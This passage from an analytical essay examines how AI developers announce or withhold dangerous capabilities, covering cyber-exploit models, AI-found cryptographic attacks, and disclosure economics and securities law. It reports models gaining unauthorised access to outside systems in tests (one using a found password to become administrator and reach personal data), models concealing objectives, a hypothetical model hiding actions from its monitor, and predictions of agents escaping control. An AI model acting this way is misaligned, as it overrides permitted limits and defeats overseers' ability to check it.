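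Anthropic's announcement emphasized the thousands of flaws, which turned out to be the weaker part of its case. Its staff seem to have known that the stronger part was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability had worried them most in testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests, likewise found that the model had improved significantly in simulated attacks with many steps.

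Epoch AI also found that some of the sceptics had been judging a preliminary version of Mythos Preview. Several early comparisons used this version, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger one. A developer can prevent such confusion, at no risk to anybody, by saying which version its figures describe.

### Attacks published in full

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that Mythos Preview had found on cryptographic algorithms. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a future US post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours to find the attack, which halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work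 of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. The new attack on the seven-round version is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It is still unusable in practice because the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ chosen messages.

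Anthropic published both the HAWK and AES methods in full. It also released demonstration code for HAWK, the model's reasoning at the moment of the AES discovery, and the researcher's prompts, including their spelling mistakes. Readers could run the HAWK code to confirm that it worked. The AES result was much harder to check, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

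Nobody was using HAWK yet, and the full AES was unaffected, so a criminal had nothing to gain from the papers. Anthropic still told HAWK's designers in June, weeks before the public, and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It did not announce a rule of publishing harmless attacks in full. But it asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences, which implies it expected to treat such a finding differently. The December statement on encryption was its first public answer to that question.

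Anthropic called the attacks in its July post "the strongest attacks we have found to date". In December the company refused to say when it had discovered the weaknesses in cryptography now in use. If the July statement was accurate, and "strongest" takes account of practical importance, Anthropic found those weaknesses after the July post, at most about four months before it confirmed them.

### Results first, models later

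OpenAI has twice told the public about a model by publishing its mathematical work. On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his posts. The model solved five of the six problems under the contestants' time limits and without internet access, scoring 35 points out of 42. Wei said OpenAI did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability "for several months".

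OpenAI posted the proofs online, so any mathematician could check them. Three former medallists, rather than official judges, had graded them for the company. Jackson pointed out in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* that outsiders would struggle to test the model itself until its release. Google announced the same score the following Monday, with grades from the olympiad's own coordinators. Google's announcement made OpenAI's result much easier to believe, though it did not verify OpenAI's account of how its model had worked. Some people objected that OpenAI had rushed to be first. In posts that Willison collected, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown replied that an olympiad board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so.

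Astra followed a similar path a year later, until attention shifted to its hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first described the model at the start of August 2026, when it published Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a risk level in its Preparedness Framework that no earlier model had reached. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company was slowing Astra down and pausing some work on it.

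In this case, the public learned of a dangerous capability within a day of OpenAI's own conclusion, while the evidence was still preliminary. OpenAI also used the announcement to deny that Astra had played any part in the recent exploitation of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*. The denial covered only Astra and left the role of any other model to be explained elsewhere.

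After more testing, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released it two days later, with the limits on its strongest hacking abilities that Axios had reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The tentative announcement in August gave defenders four weeks to prepare, rather than the two days they would have had from the September announcement alone.

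### The six cases compared

| Case | What prompted the statement | What the developer confirmed | What it withheld, and for how long | What later proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI's decision to publish its research | The model, its test scores and its general design | The full model, for nine months | Five groups replicated it; OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
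| Q*, November 2023 | Press reports from unnamed sources | Nothing directly, though Altman spoke of a "leak" | Everything, including in a later interview | Some project probably existed; the reported danger remains unconfirmed |
| Olympiad model, July 2025 | A new result | The score and the proofs | The model and its training methods, with release at least "several months" away | Google's officially graded model got the same score |
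| Claude Mythos, March and April 2026 | A leak, then a planned launch | Its existence at once, and test results twelve days later | The model, with a public one of the same class nine weeks after the launch; details of unfixed flaws | A large gain in exploiting flaws, an unclear one in finding them |
| HAWK and AES, July 2026 | Two finished research results | Both attacks, with full methods | The HAWK attack, for some weeks after its designers heard; details of several weaker attacks | By December, Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography in use |
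| Astra, August and September 2026 | Internal safety tests | A possible "critical" rating, then a definite one | The model, for four weeks after the warning; its strongest hacking abilities, still restricted at launch | OpenAI's further tests bore out its first warning |

Developers' descriptions of what a model had done have mostly proved accurate. Their warnings about what would happen next have been less accurate, since neither GPT-2 nor Mythos Preview led to the harm that many people feared. The restrictions may have helped prevent that harm, but we can't know what would have happened without them.

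The periods of restriction have become shorter, from nine months for GPT-2 to nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. Six cases are too few to establish a trend, and the models differ greatly, but competition is a plausible cause. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in models anyone can download had already made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. OpenAI had faced the same problem with GPT-2.

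Developers should decide what to withhold based on which part of the work could cause harm. OpenAI published enough about GPT-2 for others to rebuild it, but withheld the finished model because misuse would have required the model itself. Anthropic published the HAWK attack and restricted access to the model that found it. In the case of the December findings, the written method itself was dangerous.

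The table is also unavoidably biased, because it contains only capabilities that a developer announced or failed to keep secret. A capability that a company found in 2024 and kept secret would be missing, so the cases cannot show how often developers stay silent.

### Hints from employees

Much of what the public hears about unreleased models comes from staff posting under their own names. The clearest example is the olympiad result, which Wei announced on his personal account. Other researchers added details on theirs, and Altman repeated the main points. Brown wrote that people at a frontier lab "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else".

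Other posts are vaguer. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, later promised a "much better version" of the olympiad model in the coming months but gave no score or date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, published an essay around the beginning of September 2026, as the company prepared to release Astra. He predicted that AI agents would escape human control and pay for their own computing. Axios discussed the essay alongside the company's effort to look prudent before a share offering. Readers could not tell whether Ball was drawing on public incidents or on something he had seen at work.

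Critics call this promotion, with some justification. A hint costs the company nothing, outsiders can rarely test it, and it keeps attention on a product that does not exist yet. Staff often own shares as well. Wei openly advertised GPT-5 in his thread, telling readers that it was coming soon and that OpenAI was excited for them to try it.

Wei went on to explain that the olympiad model was a separate experiment and that customers would not get its abilities soon, which was an odd thing to stress if the aim was to sell GPT-5. Altman said he wanted to "set accurate expectations", in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI's Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon*. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the model, confirmed in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that the new abilities were not in GPT-5. Wei also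 recalled that in 2021 he had forecast far slower progress. He seems to have been surprised by his own result, and Brown wrote that many colleagues were surprised too.

Staff can sincerely misjudge what an unreleased model has done. In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The company followed up and found the contributions "real, but smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic had the records to correct those impressions, but the public usually gets no correction when an employee posts a similar first impression.

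Nobody is clearly responsible for a hint, either. If Tworek's better model had arrived late or not at all, OpenAI could have said it had never announced one. The record can also become harder to access. Willison copied out Wei's thread at length because people without an account on the platform could no longer read it.

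## What do listeners learn from silence, a denial or a vague confirmation?

People outside an AI company usually can't examine an unreleased model, so they have to reason from what its developer says and leaves out. Economists have studied this kind of reasoning since around 1980, mostly by modelling sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. With these models, they can work out fairly exactly what a listener may conclude from silence, and the answer depends heavily on the speaker's habits.

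### Why silence should give a speaker away

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both analyse a seller who may leave out facts but cannot lie, and both find that such a seller ends up revealing everything. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose five sellers each have one item, and the items are worth $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500. Buyers know these values but not which item is which. Each seller can prove the item's value at no cost, or say nothing. If nobody speaks, buyers pay the average, $300, for any item. The seller of the $500 item does better by proving its value. Buyers will then pay only $250, the average of the other four, for an item whose value is unproven. At that price the $400 seller speaks up too, and the average of the remaining three falls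 to $200. The $300 seller now has a reason to speak, and then so does the $200 seller, who would otherwise get $150. Only the $100 seller has nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers conclude that a silent seller has the $100 item.

The same logic would apply to a rumour that AI developers can break some widely used cipher. Every developer that can't would like people to know it. If denials have no downside and are always true, all of these developers deny the rumour, and any developer that stays silent must be able to break the cipher. In practice, several of the model's assumptions fail, so a listener could not be sure that Anthropic and OpenAI had the rumoured capability just because they left the rumours of late November unanswered.

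### Why silence survives in practice

Robert Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, added a cost to speaking, such as giving a competitor useful information. If proof costs each seller $120, the unravelling stops partway. The $500 seller still speaks, and so does the $400 seller, who keeps $280 rather than the $250 that silence would bring. The $300 seller would keep $180 after paying for proof but gets $200 by staying silent. Three sellers therefore stay silent, and buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has a bad item or a decent one that isn't worth paying to prove.

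AI developers may keep quiet even about good news when disclosing it would help rivals or attackers. Denying a false rumour takes only one sentence, but it leads people to expect a denial of the next false one. If the company then stays silent about a true rumour, people can infer that it is true.

Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the assumption that listeners know whether the speaker has anything to disclose. Suppose there are ten sellers, two for each item value of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500, and only one seller in each pair has had the item tested. The five sellers without test results have nothing to report, and their items are worth $300 on average. Sellers whose items tested at $100 or $200 can also stay silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from those five. Buyers will pay about $257 for any of these seven items, their average value,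 which is more than the two low-value tested items are worth. Sellers with higher test results still disclose them.

Many people at an AI company are like the sellers who have not tested their products. Staff who have never asked a model to attack elliptic-curve cryptography cannot honestly say that it would fail, and a press officer may not know what a research team found last week. Developers also lack the sellers' easy means of proof. A laboratory can prove that it has a way to break the cryptography by using it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't. Listeners therefore have to judge its denial by its reputation and the penalties it would face for lying.

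Listeners can also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument with a laboratory game much like the five-seller example. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom expected, senders would have reported every number above 1, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever the sender said nothing.

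Senders reported the high numbers and withheld the low ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess high, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers guessed too high when a sender said nothing, which made silence profitable. If senders holding a 1 or a 2 both say nothing, the right guess is 1.5, but a receiver who guesses 2.5 rewards the sender who hid a 2.

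The excess trust appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. People who follow AI companies are in a similar position because they learn what a company was hiding months later or not at all. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) reports similar evidence from sales of salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, makers of low-fat dressings labelled them voluntarily, while most of the fattiest dressings had no label. Once the law took effect, the dressings that had to add labels lost market share. Evidently, some shoppers had not assumed the worst about an unlabelled bottle.

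The public does not always trust silence too much. Receivers in the experiment knew that the number was from 1 to 5, but rumours have no such limits. Some of the people following the encryption story in late November responded to the silence by imagining possibilities far worse than anything the companies have confirmed.

Unravelling also requires listeners to know what the speaker wants them to believe. Every seller wants buyers to think the item is valuable, but an AI developer may want regulators to think its models are harmless and investors to think they are extraordinary. If a rumour is both alarming and flattering, a developer with nothing to hide might stay silent because it likes the attention.

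### How much a non-denial should change your mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how these complications add up. Let $p$ be the probability, before the company responds, that a laboratory holds a break. Let $d$ be the probability that a laboratory with nothing to hide would deny the rumour. Assume for now that a laboratory with a break never denies it. Then

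$$P(\text{break} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

Suppose 1,000 laboratories face such a rumour, and 100 of them (10%) hold a break. All 100 stay silent. If 80% of the 900 laboratories without a break issue a denial, the other 180 are silent too, so 100 of the 280 silent laboratories hold a break, or about 36%. If only 10% of the 900 issue a denial, 810 are silent, and the share with a break is 100 in 910, or about 11%. Silence therefore more than triples the probability of a break when most laboratories without one issue denials, but barely changes it when few do.

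| How often a laboratory with nothing denies | Probability of a break after silence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| 10% of the time | 11% |
| 50% of the time | 18% |
| 80% of the time | 36% |
| 95% of the time | 69% |
| Always | 100% |

The last row is the unravelling result. The first row describes a company whose silence reveals nothing, but only because it never comments on rumours of this kind.

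The assumption that laboratories with a break never deny it is a little too strong, since people sometimes lie, but occasional lying makes denials and silence only slightly less informative. Suppose a fifth of the laboratories with a break deny it, and 80% of those without one do too. Among 1,000 laboratories, there would be 20 false denials and 720 true ones, so a denial would still lower the probability of a break from 10% to under 3%. Silence would raise it to 31% rather than 36%.

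Listeners' starting beliefs matter more. In late November Aaronson was already convinced that the laboratories had something, while Recht, a day before the US government's warning, dismissed such talk as "irresponsible rumor mongering". Suppose two readers agree that an innocent laboratory would issue a denial 80% of the time, but one starts with a 2% belief that the laboratory has something and the other with 90%. After the same silence, the first should move to about 9% and the second to about 98%. Both have updated correctly, but they still disagree about whether there is anything to worry about.

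In practice, the hardest step is estimating $d$. The best evidence would be how a company responded to earlier rumours that turned out to be false, but few people keep track of those responses. OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman declined to discuss Q*, which suggests a habit of silence, but the company volunteered a denial that Astra had been involved in the Hugging Face incident. A company with that record will find it harder to keep a secret by saying nothing, because people know it speaks up when it can clear itself.

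### The Glomar response

Governments faced this problem long before AI companies did. In the early 1970s the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) commissioned a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific. The cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes wanted to mine the seabed. When the ship's real purpose began to leak, the agency tried to persuade news organisations not to publish it. The journalist Harriet Phillippi then requested the agency's records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA replied that it would neither confirm nor deny that such records existed.

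In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back and told the agency to explain publicly, in as much detail as it could, why even the existence of records had to stay secret. A judge could examine further evidence in private if the public explanation fell short. American lawyers have called a refusal to confirm or deny a "Glomar response" ever since.

An ordinary refusal to hand over documents reveals that the documents exist. A Glomar response ("we can neither confirm nor deny") avoids this only if the agency also gives it when there are no documents. If an official says "we have no records" whenever that is true and gives the Glomar response otherwise, the Glomar response reliably reveals that records exist. In terms of the Bayes example, a good Glomar policy keeps $d$ at zero for a whole subject, so the agency must settle the boundaries of that subject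 before anyone asks an awkward question.

A policy of never confirming or denying has serious drawbacks. The US Navy used to refuse to say whether any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. In 1985 New Zealand, which did not want them in its ports, turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the US would not say whether it was carrying any. Reassuring New Zealand about one ship would have made US silence about others more revealing. An AI developer with the same policy would have to leave false rumours uncorrected, including ones that cost people money.

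Each denial is therefore tempting, and one careless comment can spoil the policy. In 2013 the same appeals court rejected a Glomar response from the CIA about drone strikes, because the president and other senior officials had already discussed the strikes in public. A company's secret can also be revealed by its rivals' denials. If people believe that one of three laboratories has a break, and two of them truthfully deny it, people can infer that the third has it even if it says nothing. The judges in Phillippi's case asked the CIA to justify its silence, but no court asks a company to do so.

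### The rumour that P equals BQP

The rumours of 4 December are a practical test of this reasoning. According to one, OpenAI had proved that P equals BQP. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers, which are allowed to give a wrong answer up to a third of the time because repeating the calculation can make errors as rare as needed.

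Every problem in P is also in BQP. Most specialists believe BQP is larger, partly because a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could efficiently break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. If P equalled BQP, ordinary computers could in principle break both in polynomial time.

That still wouldn't mean anyone could read your email. A method whose steps grow as the hundredth power of the key length is polynomial, but for a 256-bit key it would need $256^{100} = 2^{800}$ steps. A proof might also show that a fast method exists without supplying one.

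Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, denied the rumour that OpenAI had proved P=BQP, according to 格隆汇's *OpenAI研究总监辟谣* (2026), a Chinese financial news report whose title means "OpenAI's research director refutes a rumour". He wrote that the rumour should not overshadow the US government's advice to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, beginning with critical systems. He also said OpenAI was working with other laboratories and the government to share its research results responsibly. Chen did not address a second claim also circulating at the time, that AI had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography.

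His denial was credible. A proof that P=BQP would be among the most celebrated results in computer science, and OpenAI would presumably want credit for it eventually, when a false denial would be embarrassing. But he spoke only for OpenAI, and only about a proof. He did not say that P and BQP are different, which nobody knows how to prove, or that no other laboratory had made progress on the question.

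Readers also learned nothing directly about elliptic curves from the denial. A constructive proof of P=BQP would supply a polynomial-time attack on them, but a mathematician could find an attack on elliptic curves without proving anything about quantum computers in general. Denying the proof therefore does not rule out an attack. Readers who thought Chen had denied "the cryptography rumours", or had confirmed the part he skipped, misread him.

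By the time Chen answered the rumours, the probability that the elliptic-curve claim was true was already well above 10%, because the National Security Agency had published its warning and specialists such as Valsorda had pointed to elliptic curves. Since he was answering rumours anyway, a denial would have taken only one more sentence. If the probability was 50% and he would have denied a false elliptic-curve claim 80% of the time, his silence should have raised it to 83%.

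But he would probably rarely have denied the elliptic-curve rumour even if it were false. OpenAI was consulting the government about what to disclose, and ruling out elliptic curves would have helped people narrow down the other possibilities. He said he spoke because the P=BQP rumour distracted from the official advice. He had less reason to correct the elliptic-curve rumour, which encouraged people to follow that advice, since post-quantum standards replace elliptic curves. If he would have denied it only 10% of the time, his silence moves the probability from 50% to about 53%, which seems closer to the truth than the higher figure.

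Readers could learn more from what the companies did say. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the post-quantum standards "rely on different math principles that do not share the same weaknesses". Those standards replace public-key methods (chiefly RSA, elliptic curves and an older relative of the elliptic-curve method that uses ordinary whole numbers), but not ciphers such as AES. By recommending them, the companies strongly implied that the weakness was among these public-key methods. Since RSA-2048 was reportedly unbroken, elliptic curves were the most likely candidate, whether or not Chen mentioned them.

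A few days later, on 8 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had reproduced much of the result in November. It added that the finding did not establish a breach of Bitcoin, bank transactions or communications systems. If the report is right, the people who suspected elliptic curves guessed correctly, but those who announced a break went too far. If OpenAI's researchers knew of Anthropic's result when they reproduced it, the companies' phrase "separately found" is weaker evidence that a third team could find the weakness unaided.

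Chen's post also made OpenAI's silence about later rumours more suspicious. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic had not publicly answered any of the cryptography rumours, so nobody could infer much from their silence about any one of them. Each true denial also narrows the remaining possibilities. In three days, a British official, anonymous sources and Chen had each ruled something out. Each statement reassured somebody, and some also helped an attacker decide where to look.

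### Vague claims from interested speakers

So far the speaker has been either truthful or silent. Much of what developers tell the public is vaguer, such as that a model is "a step change" or that a weakness is not "an immediate threat". Nobody can easily check such statements or punish the people who make them. Economists call statements like these cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from them.

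Suppose a weakness has a severity between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the actual value. The public wants its reaction to match the severity, so a severity of 60 should get a reaction of 60. The developer also wants stronger reactions to worse weaknesses, but it always prefers a reaction 10 points below the severity, perhaps because it fears a panic.

The developer cannot credibly announce an exact figure. If the public took such figures at face value, a developer with a severity of 60 would announce 50. The public would learn to add 10, the developer would then subtract more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that only coarse messages can remain credible. With a 10-point difference, at most two messages are possible, which we can call "not urgent" and "urgent".

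The dividing line falls at 70. People who hear "not urgent" know that the severity is between 0 and 70, and react at the midpoint, 35. People who hear "urgent" react at 85. A developer whose weakness has a severity of exactly 70 would like a reaction of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it does not care which word it uses. Below 70 it prefers the milder reaction and above 70 the stronger one, so it has no reason to lie about which side of the line the severity is on.

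The announcement reduces the public's typical error (the standard deviation) from about 29 points to about 18. If the two sides' wishes differ by only 5 points, the developer can credibly send three different messages. If they differ by 25 or more, the public learns nothing from any message, because the developer would give the same reassurance whatever it had found. The public may also ignore the developer's messages however closely the two sides agree, and the developer then has no reason to choose its words carefully.

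In this example, the reassuring message covers 70 points of the scale and the alarming one only 30. A speaker who wants calm will use the reassuring message even in some fairly bad situations. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all had reasons to want calm on 5 December, so "not an immediate threat" should have reassured people only slightly. The two companies' decision to upgrade their own systems early is better evidence because, unlike a statement, it was costly.

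The pattern reverses when the speaker wants to impress. If the developer wants reactions 10 points stronger than the facts justify, it will say "serious" for anything from 30 upwards and "minor" only for anything below that. Tworek's promise of a "much better version" of the olympiad model was a claim of the "serious" kind, so readers learned little from it. A claim that runs against the speaker's interest, such as Wei's warning about the wait, deserves more weight.

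Listeners can judge a claim better when they know which way the speaker is likely to distort it, and with AI developers this is often unclear. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed, however, that a speaker who would exaggerate to one audience in private and play things down to another may be believable in public, because a lie that pleases one audience does damage with the other. A developer preparing to sell shares would like investors to think its models are powerful and regulators to think they are under control. If it describes a finding to both at once, it has some reason not to stretch the truth in either direction, but it lacks that reason when it briefs them separately.

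## When does an incomplete statement become unlawful?

In the United States, a company may usually keep quiet about what it knows, but it may not lie to investors or mislead them with half-truths. Most of the relevant rules are in securities law, and they have mattered more to AI developers since November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

### False denials and "no comment"

The main US federal rule against fraud in buying and selling shares is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. Part (b) prohibits making an untrue statement of a material fact, or leaving out a material fact when the omission makes the rest of the statement misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who sue must also show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading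 or was reckless about whether it was.

The leading case on denials is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988). The company Basic had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks before it agreed to a merger in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued, arguing that the denials had kept the share price down. The trial court sided with Basic because the talks had not been reasonably certain to produce a deal. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. It held that when an event may or may not happen, its materiality depends on both its probability and its magnitude, so even an unlikely event can be material if it would change the company enough. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test.

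Suppose a listed AI developer is worth $1.5 trillion, and tests suggest that its best unreleased model hides some of its actions from the software that monitors it. Staff estimate a 10% chance that the company will have to abandon the model, which would cut the company's value by 20%. The expected loss is 2% of the company's value, or $30 billion, and most investors would want to know about it. If the chance were 0.1% and the cut 5%, the expected loss would be $75 million, which few shareholders in a company that size would notice. Judges also weigh how likely an event is and how much it would matter, though they don't calculate an expected loss, and the Supreme Court set no numerical threshold.

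If the chief executive knows about the test results and tells a reporter that testing found nothing worrying, investors can sue for fraud. Saying "no comment" is much safer. In a footnote, the court treated it as equivalent to silence, which is not misleading under the rule unless the speaker has a duty to disclose. The justices accepted there that selective use of "no comment" can reveal what a company is withholding, but they left companies to choose their own policy.

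*Basic* also made it easier for investors to sue over false denials. Investors in a widely traded company don't have to prove that they read the denial, because courts presume that the market price reflects public statements, though the company can try to rebut that presumption. OpenAI, which Axios described in September as in the earlier stages of its own share offering, must also obey Rule 10b-5 when it sells shares privately. But buyers of unlisted shares would normally have to prove that they relied on what the company told them.

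### Half-truths

A case against Macquarie Infrastructure settled the law on silence. The company owned a business that stored, among other things, a fuel oil with close to 3% sulphur. In 2016, according to LexBlog, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur cap, effective from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its filings, and its shares lost about 41% in 2018 after it reported a fall in storage contracts. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required the company to discuss a known trend like this, and that its silence was therefore fraud.

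In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that pure omissions do not violate part (b) of the rule, though half-truths can. A pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give that silence no special meaning. A half-truth states the truth "only so far as it goes" and leaves out critical qualifications. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared telling a half-truth to a child who has eaten a whole cake telling his parents that he had dessert.

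The developer whose model hid its actions may therefore publish nothing about its tests. If it announces that the model passed every test of whether it helps criminals, but leaves out the hidden actions, investors could argue that they understood this as a summary of the model's safety. The company would reply that it had spoken only about misuse. *Macquarie* would give a judge little help, because the court declined to say when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth. The court also left open whether silence can violate parts (a) and (c) of the rule, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices.

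Courts usually dismiss claims based on vague praise, and "a step change" is probably vague enough. They treat opinions more strictly. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis. A developer that tells investors it believes its models pose a low risk could be liable if it had not tested them, or if its own testers had advised otherwise.

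A company can also acquire a duty to speak through insider trading, its own earlier misstatements or rumours attributable to it, according to *Disclosure of Merger Negotiations*, a law article that followed the *Basic* decision. Such rumours could matter to AI developers, whose staff post freely. On 30 November, *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), a German financial news report, described how a cryptic post by an Anthropic security engineer had fed the rumours about AI and cryptography. One employee's post probably does not make a rumour attributable to the company unless the company encouraged or endorsed it, but there is little clear legal guidance. Langevoort (2025), a legal scholar, cites an earlier article, written with Mitu Gulati, on the "muddled" duty to disclose and the confusion in the case law.

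### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document a company must give the SEC before selling shares to the public. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, raising $81 billion and valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. Trading began the next day.

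Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a registration statement if the company left out a material fact that the rules required it to include. An omission that is lawful under Rule 10b-5(b) can therefore be unlawful in a registration statement. Buyers generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The rules require the company to disclose the main risks of the investment and known trends that could affect the business, but they have no separate item for unreleased models.

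Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Much of this disclosure was general. Anthropic warned that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that misaligned behaviour (models acting against their makers' intentions) in internal use could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models. It also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

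Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

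The clearest information about future models came in an amendment on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a new risk factor in which Anthropic said its estimates for future models indicated that "we may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors did not learn which model Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic had been more specific in August, but in a safety report rather than a securities filing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily and that it did not plan to release.

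Anthropic described the break-ins as events rather than possibilities, which matters legally because courts disagree about whether investors can sue a company for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California allowed investors to sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse customers' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Another appeals court had held in 2015 that such warnings concern only the future. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without a ruling.

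Critics can still object to the emphasis. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued after a close reading that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and treating alignment problems as mostly ordinary. Investors would struggle to win a case about tone, because they need to identify a particular statement or omission that misled them.

### Were the encryption findings material?

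Anthropic sent its lattice results to the US government and outside cryptographers on 16 November, the day before it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and two days before it priced the shares. If EconoTimes is right about the elliptic-curve weakness, Anthropic had known about it since October.

Investors reacted to the subject. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, reported that the shares had sunk into the $70s before reaching $107 on 30 November. That is only weak evidence that the lattice papers were material, because the rumours were about a break of RSA-2048. In a second article, however, Tangermann noted that the price held the next morning, when investors knew that the real result was much narrower. Still, a price jump does not prove that any rule required Anthropic to mention the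 research.

The rise would also limit any lawsuit. Under Section 11, buyers recover losses measured from the price they paid, capped at the offering price, so someone who bought at $83 and still held at $107 had lost nothing. Those who sold in the $70s are closer to the shareholders in *Basic*, who also missed a rise. But Basic had issued three denials, while Anthropic had said nothing publicly about its cryptographic findings. Without a misleading statement or a duty to speak, these sellers have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b).

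SEC rules bar companies from including classified information in a registration statement. A company that leaves out such information must still take care that the omission does not make what it publishes misleading. Britain learned of the later discovery through classified channels, but neither the companies nor US officials have said whether the underlying research is classified.

### Publicity and private briefings

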